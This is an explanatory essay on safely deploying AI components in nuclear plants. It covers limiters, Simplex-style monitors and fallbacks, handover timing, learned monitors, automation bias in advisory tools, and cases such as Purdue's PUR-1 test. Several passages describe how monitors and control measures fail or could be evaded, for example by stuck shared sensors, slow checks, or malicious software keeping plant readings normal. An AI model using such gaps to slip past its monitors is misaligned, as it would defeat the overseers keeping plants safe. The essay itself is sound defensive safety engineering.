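With 2 points of sensor error, six well-timed changes in a row could bring the reading to 109.5 and trip the reactor. A properly working network would rarely time its changes this way, but the argument has to cover the possibility. The designers could restore the margin by making the limiter wait after each change until the oscillation dies down.

The argument depends on the limiter, so its failures matter too. If the AI component constantly outputs commands that exceed what the plant can take, every limiter failure causes a trip. For a limiter that is ordinary control equipment, ONR's minimum of about 0.1 failures a year applies, adding about one demand on the safety systems every ten years. That is a fifth of the 0.5 demands a year that analysts might assume for a new AI component without a limiter.

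### Damage that builds up slowly

The margin calculation leaves out wear. At 1 point a minute, the AI component can take the power from 100 per cent down to 95 and back in ten minutes. If it does this all year, it completes about 52,000 cycles without crossing a limit. A reactor that reduced its power twice a day would take about 70 years to complete as many. Each change wears the valves and pumps that respond to it, and when one of them fails, perhaps years later, the failure creates a demand on the safety systems. If the worn part also belongs to a safety system, its failure may block a safety action as well.

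Operators already see wear from deliberate power changes. EDF, the French state-owned utility, reported in 2026 that its adjustments to nuclear output had doubled, from 15 terawatt-hours in 2019 to more than 30 in 2024. According to C3 Newsmag's *EDF Warns Solar, Wind Surge Straining Nuclear Fleet Costs*, EDF finds that the more frequent changes wear out turbines and pumps faster and could cost it hundreds of millions of euros over time. French reactors often reduce their power by much more than 5 points, so these figures don't measure the damage from 52,000 small cycles.

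Developers can train a network to reduce equipment wear. The learned supervisor in *A Digital Twin Framework* weighs pump wear against the power that the grid requests. But to cover every possible output, analysts have to assume that such training failed. They can treat accumulated wear as part of the plant's state and limit it. For example, the limiter could allow a total of 40 points of movement a day, enough for four full cycles, and then hold the setpoint until midnight. That would cut the yearly maximum from about 52,000 cycles to 1,460, which engineers can compare with the tested life of the valves. Holding the setpoint is harmless here because every value between 95 and 100 is acceptable.

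Some slow effects come from the reactor's physics. Xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, builds up and disappears over hours, so a power change in the morning can still distort how power is distributed in the core that evening. A reachability calculation that covers only the next half-hour would miss this distortion.

Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, trained neural networks to control a simulated reactor with this kind of memory. The networks adjusted the concentration of boron, another neutron absorber, in the cooling water as the reactor's power followed changing demand. They learned by imitating a conventional optimiser that could add at most 3 kilograms of boron solution or 10 kilograms of water a second. The balance of power between the top and bottom of the core had to stay within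 5 percentage points of its target for 48 hours. Depending on their design, the networks achieved this in about 94 to 97 per cent of runs with familiar patterns of demand, but in only 10 to 26 per cent of runs where demand abruptly changed direction. The optimiser succeeded in all of these runs, so the limit was achievable and the failures came from the networks' commands.

Commands of this size are therefore unlikely to be harmless in every sequence. An operator could narrow the permitted range, but the reactor might then be unable to follow the demand. The alternative is to have a monitor check each command against the state of the plant.

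### Outputs that are safe only one at a time

Limits that keep each output harmless on its own may not keep a combination of outputs harmless. Suppose an AI component sets the reactor's power between 95 and 100 per cent and the coolant flow between 90 and 100 per cent. The reactor trips if the power divided by the flow exceeds 1.10. Normally the power is 98 and the flow 100. Raising only the power to 100 gives a ratio of 1.00, and reducing only the flow to 90 gives 1.09, so neither change alone trips the reactor. If the component makes both changes, the ratio is 1.11 and the reactor trips.

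The designers could solve this with a joint limit, such as never letting the power exceed 1.05 times the flow. At full power, the flow would then have to be at least 95.3 per cent. A joint limit needs one limiter that handles both outputs. *Numerical Demonstration of Multiple Actuator Constraint Enforcement Algorithm* (2022) describes such a limiter for a molten-salt loop, a variant of the reference governor that chooses all the setpoints together by solving an optimisation problem. If two suppliers each install an AI component with its own limiter, neither limiter can enforce a joint limit, so the analysts have to show that every combination of outputs is safe.

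The difficulty grows quickly when an AI component can take many different actions. A component with 50 possible commands can issue about 10¹⁷ different sequences of ten commands. Reachability analysis can cover a vast number of sequences at once if the outputs are numbers that affect the plant smoothly. It helps much less if the commands start pumps, isolate pipes and switch power supplies, because each command changes how the plant responds to the next. Adelard considers the all-outputs argument feasible only for simple outputs or physically constrained systems. One of its examples is a robot confined by walls to an area where it cannot cause a hazard, however complicated its movement planning is.

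### Confining a learned controller

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for the PSAM 18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, Bye (2026) considers what a nuclear plant would require of a learned controller. The example comes from the chemical industry, where engineers trained a network to control the level in a tank because a conventional controller was unsuitable. The trained network worked perfectly.

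Bye's first requirement is confinement, which means limiting what the controller can receive and send. Fewer inputs make testing more practical. Engineers can test every value of a single level reading, but not every combination of the last ten readings, so the network's memory has to be limited too. Bye relies on confinement and testing to establish what can go wrong and how likely it is, and on back-up safety systems to deal with the consequences.

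This is a weaker argument than showing that every output is harmless, because a failure of the controller may still create a demand. For some tanks, the designers could show that no command to the inlet valve can cause a flood, provided the overflow pipe can carry away more water than the valve delivers when fully open. They would still need something else to stop the tank from running dry.

Bye does not settle which criteria a system must meet to count as confined, and warns of hidden links and unforeseen common-cause failures. At Browns Ferry, for example, an analyst who considered only the devices' intended commands would have missed the flood of messages that stopped the pumps. An AI component's outputs therefore include the number of messages it sends and even the current it draws from a shared power supply.

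### A random number generator would also pass

Adelard points out that showing all outputs to be harmless does not justify using AI, because a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as harmless. In the power example, the generator would have the same 4-point margin. To meet their duty to reduce risks, British operators also need to show that the AI component is preferable to a conventional one.

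Usefulness is much easier to demonstrate than a very low failure rate. Suppose a conventional controller keeps a 1,000-megawatt reactor at an average of 99 per cent power and the AI component keeps it at 99.5 per cent. The difference is 5 megawatts, or about 44,000 megawatt-hours a year, and a few months of records might be enough to confirm it. The comparison should include wear and extra maintenance, which could cancel the gain.

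As the random number generator shows, the safety argument does not depend on what is behind the limits. The main advantage is that developers can retrain the network without redoing the argument, provided that its connections and limits stay the same. Winther and Fredriksen make the same point about networks that keep learning in service, and Adelard would restrict such networks to uses where the plant can tolerate any future behaviour. The operator still has to check that the network is useful after each change, because a retrained network may perform worse than the conventional controller it replaced.

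## Monitors that take over when the AI misbehaves

Fixed limits can leave an AI component too little freedom to do its job, as with the networks that controlled boron in a simulated reactor. In such cases, a monitor can make a wider range of commands acceptable by checking the component against the current state of the plant and handing control to a simpler controller before the plant reaches a limit.

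### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and other computer scientists developed the best-known arrangement of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It combines an untrusted controller, which performs well but which nobody can fully verify, with a trusted one that performs less well but is simple enough to analyse completely. Here the untrusted controller is the AI component and the trusted one is the fallback. A monitor sits between them and the plant, and repeats the same steps many times a minute:

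1. The AI component reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where the plant could go if it accepts the command.
3. If the fallback could still bring the plant back from there, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If not, the monitor connects the fallback to the plant and leaves it in control until the plant is well inside its normal range.

The safety argument depends on the fallback, the monitor and the engineers' model of the plant, so developers can retrain the network without repeating the argument, as they can with fixed limits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, count this among the main advantages of runtime assurance, the family of methods that includes Simplex. They add that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

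Other designs correct the AI component's command instead of replacing the controller. A safety filter changes each command as little as it can, but it may have to solve a difficult optimisation problem many times a second, and near a limit it can switch on and off rapidly and wear out valves. A blending controller averages the AI component's command with the backup controller's, which can steer a vehicle straight into an obstacle if one controller tries to pass it on the left and the other on the right.

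### When to hand over

A monitor that waits for the plant to cross a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

The monitor therefore needs to know the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines them as states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits, and within the recoverable set, from then on. Let R be that set, and let τ be the longest time that can pass before the fallback's commands take effect. Write Reach(x, τ) for every state the plant could enter from its present state x during that time, whatever the AI component commands. The switching rule is:

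leave the AI component in control only while Reach(x, τ) lies inside R

The state x includes the positions of valves and rods. If the AI component has closed a valve that takes 20 seconds to reopen, the fallback starts with that valve closed, and R has to allow for this.

Calculating Reach(x, τ) afresh for every check can take too long, so engineers often shrink R by a fixed margin, the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. Suppose that a reactor trips if its coolant temperature passes 330 °C, and that the AI component can raise the temperature by at most 0.5 °C a second. Detecting the problem and switching controllers takes 4 seconds. Heat already stored in the fuel then raises the temperature by up to 3 °C more before the fallback can turn it around. The monitor's thermometer may also read up to 1 °C lower than the trip system's. The handover must start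 by

330 − (0.5 × 4) − 3 − 1 = 324 °C

In the worst case, the trip system reads 325 °C when the monitor reads 324 °C. The trip system's reading reaches 327 °C when the fallback takes control, then peaks at 330 °C, which does not trip the reactor.

If the plant normally runs at 320 °C, the temperature can rise 4 degrees before the handover from the AI component must start. If switching took 10 seconds instead of 4, the handover would have to start by 321 °C, leaving a margin of only 1 degree. A slow monitor can therefore be safe but leave the AI component too narrow a temperature range to be worth installing.

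The 3 °C of overshoot also assumes that the fallback takes over without a sudden jump in its output. Many conventional controllers add up past errors and use the total to correct their output. If such a controller runs in the background while the AI component holds the temperature slightly away from the controller's target, the total keeps growing, and the controller's first command after the handover may be extreme. Designers prevent this by continually resetting the fallback so that its output matches the valve's actual position.

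### A robot that had to stay within a metre of its path

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a Simplex monitor on a wheeled robot meant to deliver parcels along pavements. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. It had two conventional path-following controllers as fallbacks, one slow and one fast. For each, a laptop spent about 100 minutes calculating the positions and headings from which that fallback could recover. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor then predicted where the current command would take the robot and checked whether a fallback could recover from there. To imitate a fault, the researchers reversed the untrusted controller's steering.

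In a simulation that used the same equations as the calculation, predicting one step ahead was enough. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same setting failed badly. Added up over both fallbacks, their combination and three degrees of bend, the results on circular tracks were:

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Handovers | Breaches of the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
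|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 metres |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 metres |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 metres |

The equations left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond, so the real robot took longer to recover than the monitor allowed for. The engineers in the temperature example would make the same mistake if they assumed that switching takes half a second when it takes 4 seconds. They would then set the handover at 325.75 °C, and the trip system's reading could reach 331.75 °C.

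The researchers found the 0.75-second setting by trial, and they suggest building the missing physics into the calculation instead. Seventy handovers without a breach are not much evidence. Even if they were independent and typical of real faults, they would show only that the failure rate is below about one in 24 handovers, at 95 per cent confidence.

In simulation, having two fallbacks available let the untrusted controller stray further before a handover, up to 0.71 metres compared with 0.60 or 0.66 for either fallback alone. But at the half-second setting, there were three breaches with both fallbacks available and none with either alone. The researchers attribute the breaches to switches straight to the faster fallback.

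The last test used a neural network that had learned to steer from recordings of a person driving the robot. In three runs on an urban track, with the monitor's lookahead set to 0.6 seconds, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres. Excluding handovers at the start and end of the track, the fallbacks took over three times in all, for about a second at most. The network drove well, so the monitor had little to correct. The test with reversed steering is better evidence of what happens when a controller fails.

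### Acting before the safety system has to

An AI component that could overheat the coolant needs a monitor, even though the reactor's safety system would also stop it. Under the rule's second clause, a failure of the component must not cause a trip. The monitor should switch to the fallback early enough to keep the plant away from the trip limit.

In the earlier example, the plant has 0.7 demands a year and an AI component adds 0.5. If the monitor and fallback prevent nine out of ten of the extra demands, a modest claim for ordinary control equipment, the total falls from 1.2 demands a year to 0.75. With safety systems that fail once in 10,000 demands, the accident frequency falls from 0.00012 a year to 0.000075, only 7 per cent above the level without the AI component.

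The fallback can also be milder than a trip. It might lower the power by a few per cent and keep the plant running.

A monitor doesn't help if it weakens the safety system, so the restrictions on an AI component's connections apply to the monitor too. If the handover fails, the trip at 330 °C has to work exactly as it would without a monitor.

### What a monitor can watch

A Simplex monitor checks the AI component's commands and their effect on the plant. Other monitors check for problems earlier, in the component's inputs or in the component itself.

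| What the monitor watches | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sensors that disagree, readings unlike the training data | Familiar readings that the network handles wrongly |
| Internal state | Low confidence, unusual activity in the network's layers, late calculations | Confident mistakes |
| Outputs | Commands that would take the plant outside the recoverable states | Slow wear, and anything else missing from the monitor's model of the plant |

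The network described earlier wrongly learned to cut the feedwater whenever a certain pump starts. If technicians test that pump at full power, a monitor that checks each input separately would detect nothing unusual, because the pump does sometimes run and full power is normal. A monitor that checks combinations of inputs could raise the alarm before the network sends a wrong command. A monitor of the network's confidence would probably miss the problem, because in the training data a cut always followed the pump's start. A monitor of outputs would catch the problem without information about the pump, but only once the cut threatened to lower the water level too far.

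Of these monitors, only the output monitor can support a guarantee, because it catches dangerous commands whatever their cause, provided its plant model and sensors can reveal the danger. The others can give earlier warning, but they add false alarms, and retraining may change what normal activity inside the network looks like.

A stuck sensor can still stop an output monitor from working. If the monitor shares a thermometer with the AI component and the thermometer sticks at 318 °C, the monitor will never take control away from the AI component. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, or several whose readings it can compare.

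A monitor can similarly miss malicious software that keeps the plant's readings normal while preparing an attack. *S3A* (2012), which adapts Simplex to security, has the monitor watch the computer's behaviour as well as the plant's.

### False handovers and handing back

A false handover replaces a healthy AI component with a less capable controller. One may do little harm, but each disturbs the plant slightly, and if they happen often, the operator will be tempted to loosen the monitor's settings.

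PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, has a digital twin, a live computer model that compares the reactor's readings with its predictions. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe an alarm threshold with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check. At one check a second, that would be 4,320 false alarms a day. They suggest counting alarms over a period, so that brief disturbances are not mistaken for lasting faults.

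Waiting for more evidence uses up some of the margin. If random noise pushed the thermometer over the threshold once in 1,000 checks, a monitor that checked once a second would hand over falsely about 86 times a day. Requiring three high readings in a row would reduce false handovers to about one in 30 years, if the errors were independent. But the two extra seconds would allow another 1 °C of heating, so the handover would have to start at 323 °C instead of 324 °C. Requiring repeated readings also wouldn't protect against a sensor that drifts upwards, because its errors all point the same way.

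Designing the robot's monitor involved the same choice. The monitor used nearby points to estimate the bend in the path. Using a short stretch of path made the estimate sensitive to noise and caused false handovers, while using a long one could hide a sharp turn. Jäger and colleagues chose the long stretch for the real robot, but they still recorded a false handover when the navigation software redrew the path and the bend appeared to jump.

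Once the fallback has returned the plant to a safe state, a person or a system must decide when the AI component may resume. If the monitor returned control to the AI at 323.9 °C, the AI and the fallback might alternate every few seconds. The robot's monitor waited until the robot was inside a smaller region around the path, where the researchers had proved that the fallback was stable.

Handing control back to the AI component automatically makes sense if a passing disturbance caused the misbehaviour, but a faulty component will fail again. A component that regained control every ten minutes and misbehaved each time would cause 144 handovers a day. If one handover in 1,000 ended in a trip, the daily chance of a trip would be about 13 per cent. A nuclear operator would do better to keep the component disconnected until an engineer has found the cause.

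### When the monitor or the fallback fails

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback both run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the AI component, a fault in the operating system can stop all three. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that runs the monitor and the fallback on a separate programmable chip, where a crash in the main processor cannot affect them.

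Designers can also guard against monitor failure by applying the de-energise-to-trip principle. The AI component keeps control only while the monitor continuously sends a permission signal. If the monitor crashes or loses power, the signal stops and the fallback takes over.

A monitor can also be too slow. The robot's monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at its slowest, well within the 50 milliseconds available. However, the measurements cover only about 68 minutes of operation. A longer run might produce a slower decision, so the researchers want a formal analysis of the timing.

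The fallback may sit unused for months, so its failures are easier to overlook. If it develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average and technicians test it once a year, it will be out of order about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4 per cent. The most realistic test is a planned handover, which also shows whether the switch works.

### Monitors that are themselves AI

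Some conditions are hard to express as a fixed limit. A learned monitor might detect an unusual pattern across hundreds of sensors that no engineer would have thought to write down. But nobody can list all the ways it could fail either, and it may share blind spots with the AI component it monitors.

A learned monitor, like an AI component that requests trips, is safest when it can request a handover but never prevent one. A conventional monitor then still hands over at 324 °C, whatever the learned monitor does.

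The risk is greater if the conventional check relies on a learned prediction, as in the design for semi-autonomous control of PUR-1 that Chatzidakis (2026) presented in March. Fixed rules first narrow the list of possible actions. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, forecasts what each remaining action would do. The system excludes any action that would break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. The constraints are explicit, but an unsafe action will pass if the transformer wrongly predicts that it meets them.

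Average accuracy is a poor measure of that risk. One of the networks in the PUR-1 twin predicts how neutrons are distributed in the core. Its average error was 3.6 per cent, but the error reached 70 per cent in places, mainly near the control rods and the edges of the modelled region. Theos and colleagues also warn that such models become unreliable outside their training conditions, which is when a monitor matters most.

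Another approach is to have a network produce evidence that conventional software can check. A neural certificate is a network that assigns a number to each state. These numbers must meet certain mathematical conditions for the plant to stay safe, but checking every possible state can be too slow. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a check that runs during operation and needs to cover only the states the plant might soon enter. This still requires an accurate model of the plant, but it doesn't require trusting the network that proposed the certificate.

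### When no conventional controller can do the job

Operators may want an AI component because no conventional controller can handle the task. A conventional fallback therefore couldn't continue the task, but it may only need to bring the plant to a safe state.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System performs only one manoeuvre. It rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times, and at about the third call the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could not have flown the training mission, but it didn't need that ability to prevent the crash.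 The untrusted controller in this case was a person, but the same system could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

A reactor's equivalent might be to lower the power slowly and hold it there. This works if the plant can reach that state without causing a trip and stay in it for as long as necessary.

When even a simple backup controller is too hard to verify in advance, the monitor can check its plans one at a time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows both the main and backup controllers to be unverified. Before the monitor accepts a command from the main controller, the backup controller must supply a sequence of commands that would keep the system safe afterwards. The monitor checks the sequence and stores it. If the next check fails or takes too long, the monitor carries out the last sequence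 it stored. In a simulated case study with groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The proof requires a safe plan at the start and a model that matches the real aircraft. Matching the model to the aircraft is the harder condition to meet, as the robot showed.

Neither method suits a task whose harm appears slowly, such as planning turbine maintenance, because going back to the old schedule will not undo years of wear.

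### Remote control of Purdue's reactor

*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, July 2026) describes a test on PUR-1, a reactor in Indiana. Computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power in real time through a cloud service in Virginia. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments.

The computers moved only one auxiliary rod, to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady. Theos and colleagues describe this rod as indium foil in a sealed plastic container, which a motor moves up and down in the reactor pool. It changes the power slightly by displacing water, and it is separate from the reactor's three control rods.

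The team first used an automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The laboratory says this model ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics, so it is unclear how directly the model controlled the real rod's movements. The announcement gives no figures for how steady the power was or how long the test lasted.

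The reactor's own safety system stayed in full control throughout. In the layout that Theos and colleagues describe, readings leave the reactor's control system through a one-way data diode, and commands from the digital twin go only to the auxiliary rod's separate controller. A faulty AI component therefore has no data path through which to block a trip, which satisfies the first clause of the rule.

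The second clause is harder to judge, because the rod and the safety system are still connected through the core. Moving the rod changes the reactor's power and therefore the neutron detectors' readings, so a wrong movement could in principle cause a trip. The rod's small effect limits this risk. The ultrasonic sensor that measured the rod's position also gave false readings when its ultrasound bounced off nearby objects, until the researchers repositioned it and filtered the signal.

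PUR-1 is also a low-risk place for such a test. According to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), it produces about enough energy to run ten microwave ovens. It has very little decay heat to remove after a trip, so an unnecessary shutdown is much less of a problem than at a power plant.

Remote control also adds delay. The twin has to complete each cycle within one second, and in separate tests encrypting and sending the readings took 0.39 seconds on average. In the temperature example, each extra second before a handover reduces the margin by half a degree. If messages go missing, the twin can estimate the reactor's state from a model until they resume. A power plant would need a limit on how long its controller could rely on such estimates before a local fallback took over.

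### China's plan for AI throughout a reactor's life

The Institute of Modern Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has proposed a much larger role for AI. Its *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes "AI for ADANES", a road map released on 17 July 2026 for embedding AI across the whole life cycle of accelerator-driven advanced nuclear energy systems. It presents the plan as a way to use AI in fields with "zero tolerance for safety failures". Stating that aim doesn't establish what would protect a plant if its AI failed.

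The core of an accelerator-driven reactor cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, so an accelerator has to keep supplying neutrons. If the beam stops, the chain reaction dies away, although the fuel still gives off decay heat. The plant would need a conventional beam shut-off that the AI could not block or delay, and cooling that worked without the AI. A limit on the beam current could also keep many AI errors from causing a trip.

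Using AI across the whole life cycle could weaken these protections if the AI also helped to design the core. Let k be the average number of neutrons that each neutron in the chain reaction produces in the next generation. The power is proportional to the beam current divided by 1 − k. If the designers intended k to be 0.97 but an error in the AI's calculations made it 0.98, the same beam would produce 50 per cent more power. A current limit based on the intended value would be too high. The operator would have to measure k on the real core, with instruments and methods that do not depend on the AI's model.

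## When the AI only advises people

Many of the AI systems that nuclear plants are buying aren't connected to any controls. They show a person a warning, a forecast or a paragraph of text, and the person decides what to do with it. An error can still affect the plant if that person believes it, even though the system can't pass a voltage surge or corrupted message to the safety equipment and so seems to satisfy the first clause completely.

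### How advice reaches the plant

Some safety actions depend on people, and wrong information can keep people from taking them. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling because a misleading reading convinced them that the reactor held too much water, and about half the core melted. An AI summary could mislead a crew in the same way.

An AI display can block a safety action just by delaying the people who must take it. In the Turkey Point simulator tests, the slowest crew started the emergency pumps by hand with less than a minute to spare. If an AI display had wrongly listed the pumps as running and delayed that crew by another minute, they would have started the pumps too late.

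Alarm filters carry a similar risk. A serious fault can set off more alarms than operators can read, and an AI component could pick out the important ones. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an imagined control room where such a filter classes a gradual drop in coolant pressure as benign and hides it. A real reactor would normally still trip automatically when the pressure reached its limit. But the crew would have lost time in which they might have prevented the trip, so the missed warning would break the second clause even if every safety system worked. If the filter can also hide an alarm that prompts a manual safety action, it belongs to the safety system under ONR's definition, whatever its supplier calls it.

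A false warning can lead to a needless shutdown. An AI component that monitors vibration might wrongly predict that a coolant pump is about to seize, and the shift supervisor might shut the reactor down to be safe. Operators already start many of the unplanned shutdowns in the US on their own judgment. If the AI component gives 20 false warnings a year and the crew shuts the reactor down after one in 40 of them, it adds 0.5 shutdowns a year, as many as the faulty feedwater controller in the earlier example.

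Bad maintenance advice does its harm more slowly, as with the tool that wore out a turbine by cutting its inspections. It can also defeat the separation between redundant equipment. If an AI component drafts the calibration instructions for all four channels of a trip system and gets one value wrong, technicians who follow the instructions correctly may put the same error into every channel, and the isolators between the channels won't prevent it.

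### Automation bias

People who work with automated aids tend to rely on them too much and to discount evidence against them, which psychologists call automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes its two forms. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning, and an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it.

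Errors of omission matter because they turn two checks into one. Let a be the chance that the AI component misses a real fault, and h the chance that the operators also miss it when the AI gives no warning. If they always respond to a correct warning, the chance that a fault goes unnoticed is

a × h

Suppose operators working alone miss one fault in 20, and an AI component misses one in 10. If the operators keep checking as carefully as before, and so miss only one in 20 of the faults the AI misses, one fault in 200 goes undetected. If they relax and miss half of the faults the AI misses, one in 20 goes undetected, the same as without the AI. If they stop checking, one in 10 goes undetected, twice as many as without the AI.

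A more accurate tool can make this worse, because people learn from experience that checking is usually a waste of time. Stein points out that an aid which is right 95 per cent of the time may cause its most serious failures after users have learned this. Suppose an AI component misses one fault in 50 and its users catch a tenth of those misses. One fault in 56 then gets through, compared with one in 100 for the cruder tool if its users catch nine-tenths of its misses. A supplier's accuracy figure gives only a, and the safety case needs h as well.

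### How often people follow wrong advice

Most of the measurements come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer on whether the proportion was above 25 per cent. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

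The 38 reversals were about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments. This rate understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because the total includes cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The sample was too small for more than descriptive statistics. Still, Stein finds similar rates, from 6 to 11 per cent, across several controlled studies of clinical decision aids.

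A test with mammograms produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 images to 27 radiologists, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
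|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the cases with misleading advice wrong. The drop in accuracy is measured from good advice to bad advice, so it is larger than the harm bad advice does compared with no advice.

The closest parallel to a needless reactor shutdown comes from aviation. Pilots told researchers that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but Stein reports that they did so in a simulator. An operator's confident statement in an interview is therefore poor evidence for a safety case.

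Experiments on nuclear tasks have mostly measured the benefits of automation. At the Halden research reactor project in Norway in 1991, a rule-based diagnostic program improved operators' diagnoses on a full simulator, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. In a later experiment, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. More automation improved performance and reduced mental workload, but operators knew less about the state of the plant, which could matter a great deal if the automation failed.

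A safety case would need a figure for how often licensed operators follow a wrong answer from a modern AI system, and neither experiment gives one. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, a review for Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) found that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models. The team has begun its own experiments, including one on whether colour-coding an AI's confidence changes what people check.

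Nuclear operators may do better than the medical figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online volunteers with little reason to take care. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy were also less prone to the bias than the general public. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so trained operators aren't necessarily immune.

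### The RegLab exercise

Regulators have started to work on these problems with the industry in RegLab, a regulatory sandbox project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Regulators, plant operators and developers examine a hypothetical use of a new technology before anyone has to license a real one. The first exercise included organisations from Canada, France, Japan, Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States, among them the CNSC, ONR and NRC. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the first in-person workshop, which about 30 people attended in Toronto in October 2025.

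The participants considered an AI system that would monitor real-time data from many sensors and flag unexpected behaviour. Its four purposes were finding faults early, managing the plant's changing level of risk, scheduling maintenance, and justifying operation closer to the plant's limits. They wrote a mock safety case for the system and examined it over two workshops.

Operating closer to the limits is the riskiest of these purposes under the second clause. A plant that runs at 320 °C and trips at 330 °C can absorb a disturbance of 8 degrees. If the AI system finds no anomalies and the operator therefore raises the temperature to 325 °C, the same disturbance trips the reactor. A fault that the AI system missed has then caused a demand on the safety systems, even though the AI system has no access to any control.

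The group saw benefits, such as earlier detection of faults, but concluded that explainability alone is not enough where safety consequences are high. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* explains that AI systems should "show their working" in a form that others can measure and audit, but that defence in depth remains the foundation. Participants wanted diverse and redundant barriers for operation near the limits. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), these could include fixed rules or physics models that check the AI's output, and tight boundaries that keep the system within the conditions it was trained on.

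An explanation can help a person find an error in the AI's advice, but if the person accepts the explanation and misses the error, the plant has no protection. Experiments show that this happens. In a large randomised study that Stein cites, deliberately biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When explanations were added, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point improvement could be due to chance.

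Explanations do help in some settings. In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), factory workers inspecting electronic products had a median error rate five times lower with an AI that explained its results than with one that did not. Radiologists looking for lung lesions also improved. Both groups could compare the explanation with the product or X-ray in front of them. Someone who reads that a pump bearing will fail in three weeks can't check the prediction as directly.

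RegLab did not test any software or operators, so its conclusion is the considered opinion of people who would have to approve or run such a system. It also identified poor training data as a separate obstacle, and explanations cannot make up for faults missing from that data.

### What American plants use now

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October IEEE Spectrum article reporting that suppliers have offered AI tools to nearly all of the 94 US reactors this year, and that most have accepted. The most widely available is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August with support from industry bodies. Nuclearn, a competitor, counts more than 65 American partners. IEEE Spectrum concluded that both companies' language models give their output to people and "don't go anywhere near power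 plant operations".

That is true of their connections, but the tools do more than paperwork. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two assistants in NIVA, one that answers questions from regulatory and technical documents and one that searches records of past events at nuclear plants. Engineers check such records for problems elsewhere before they change something. If the search misses the Browns Ferry shutdown, an engineer may conclude that nobody has had trouble with pump controllers on a shared network, so even a search tool can cause an error of omission.

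A third assistant, for troubleshooting, was due to enter a pilot later in 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes its purpose as AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions, which would put it close to decisions about safety equipment.

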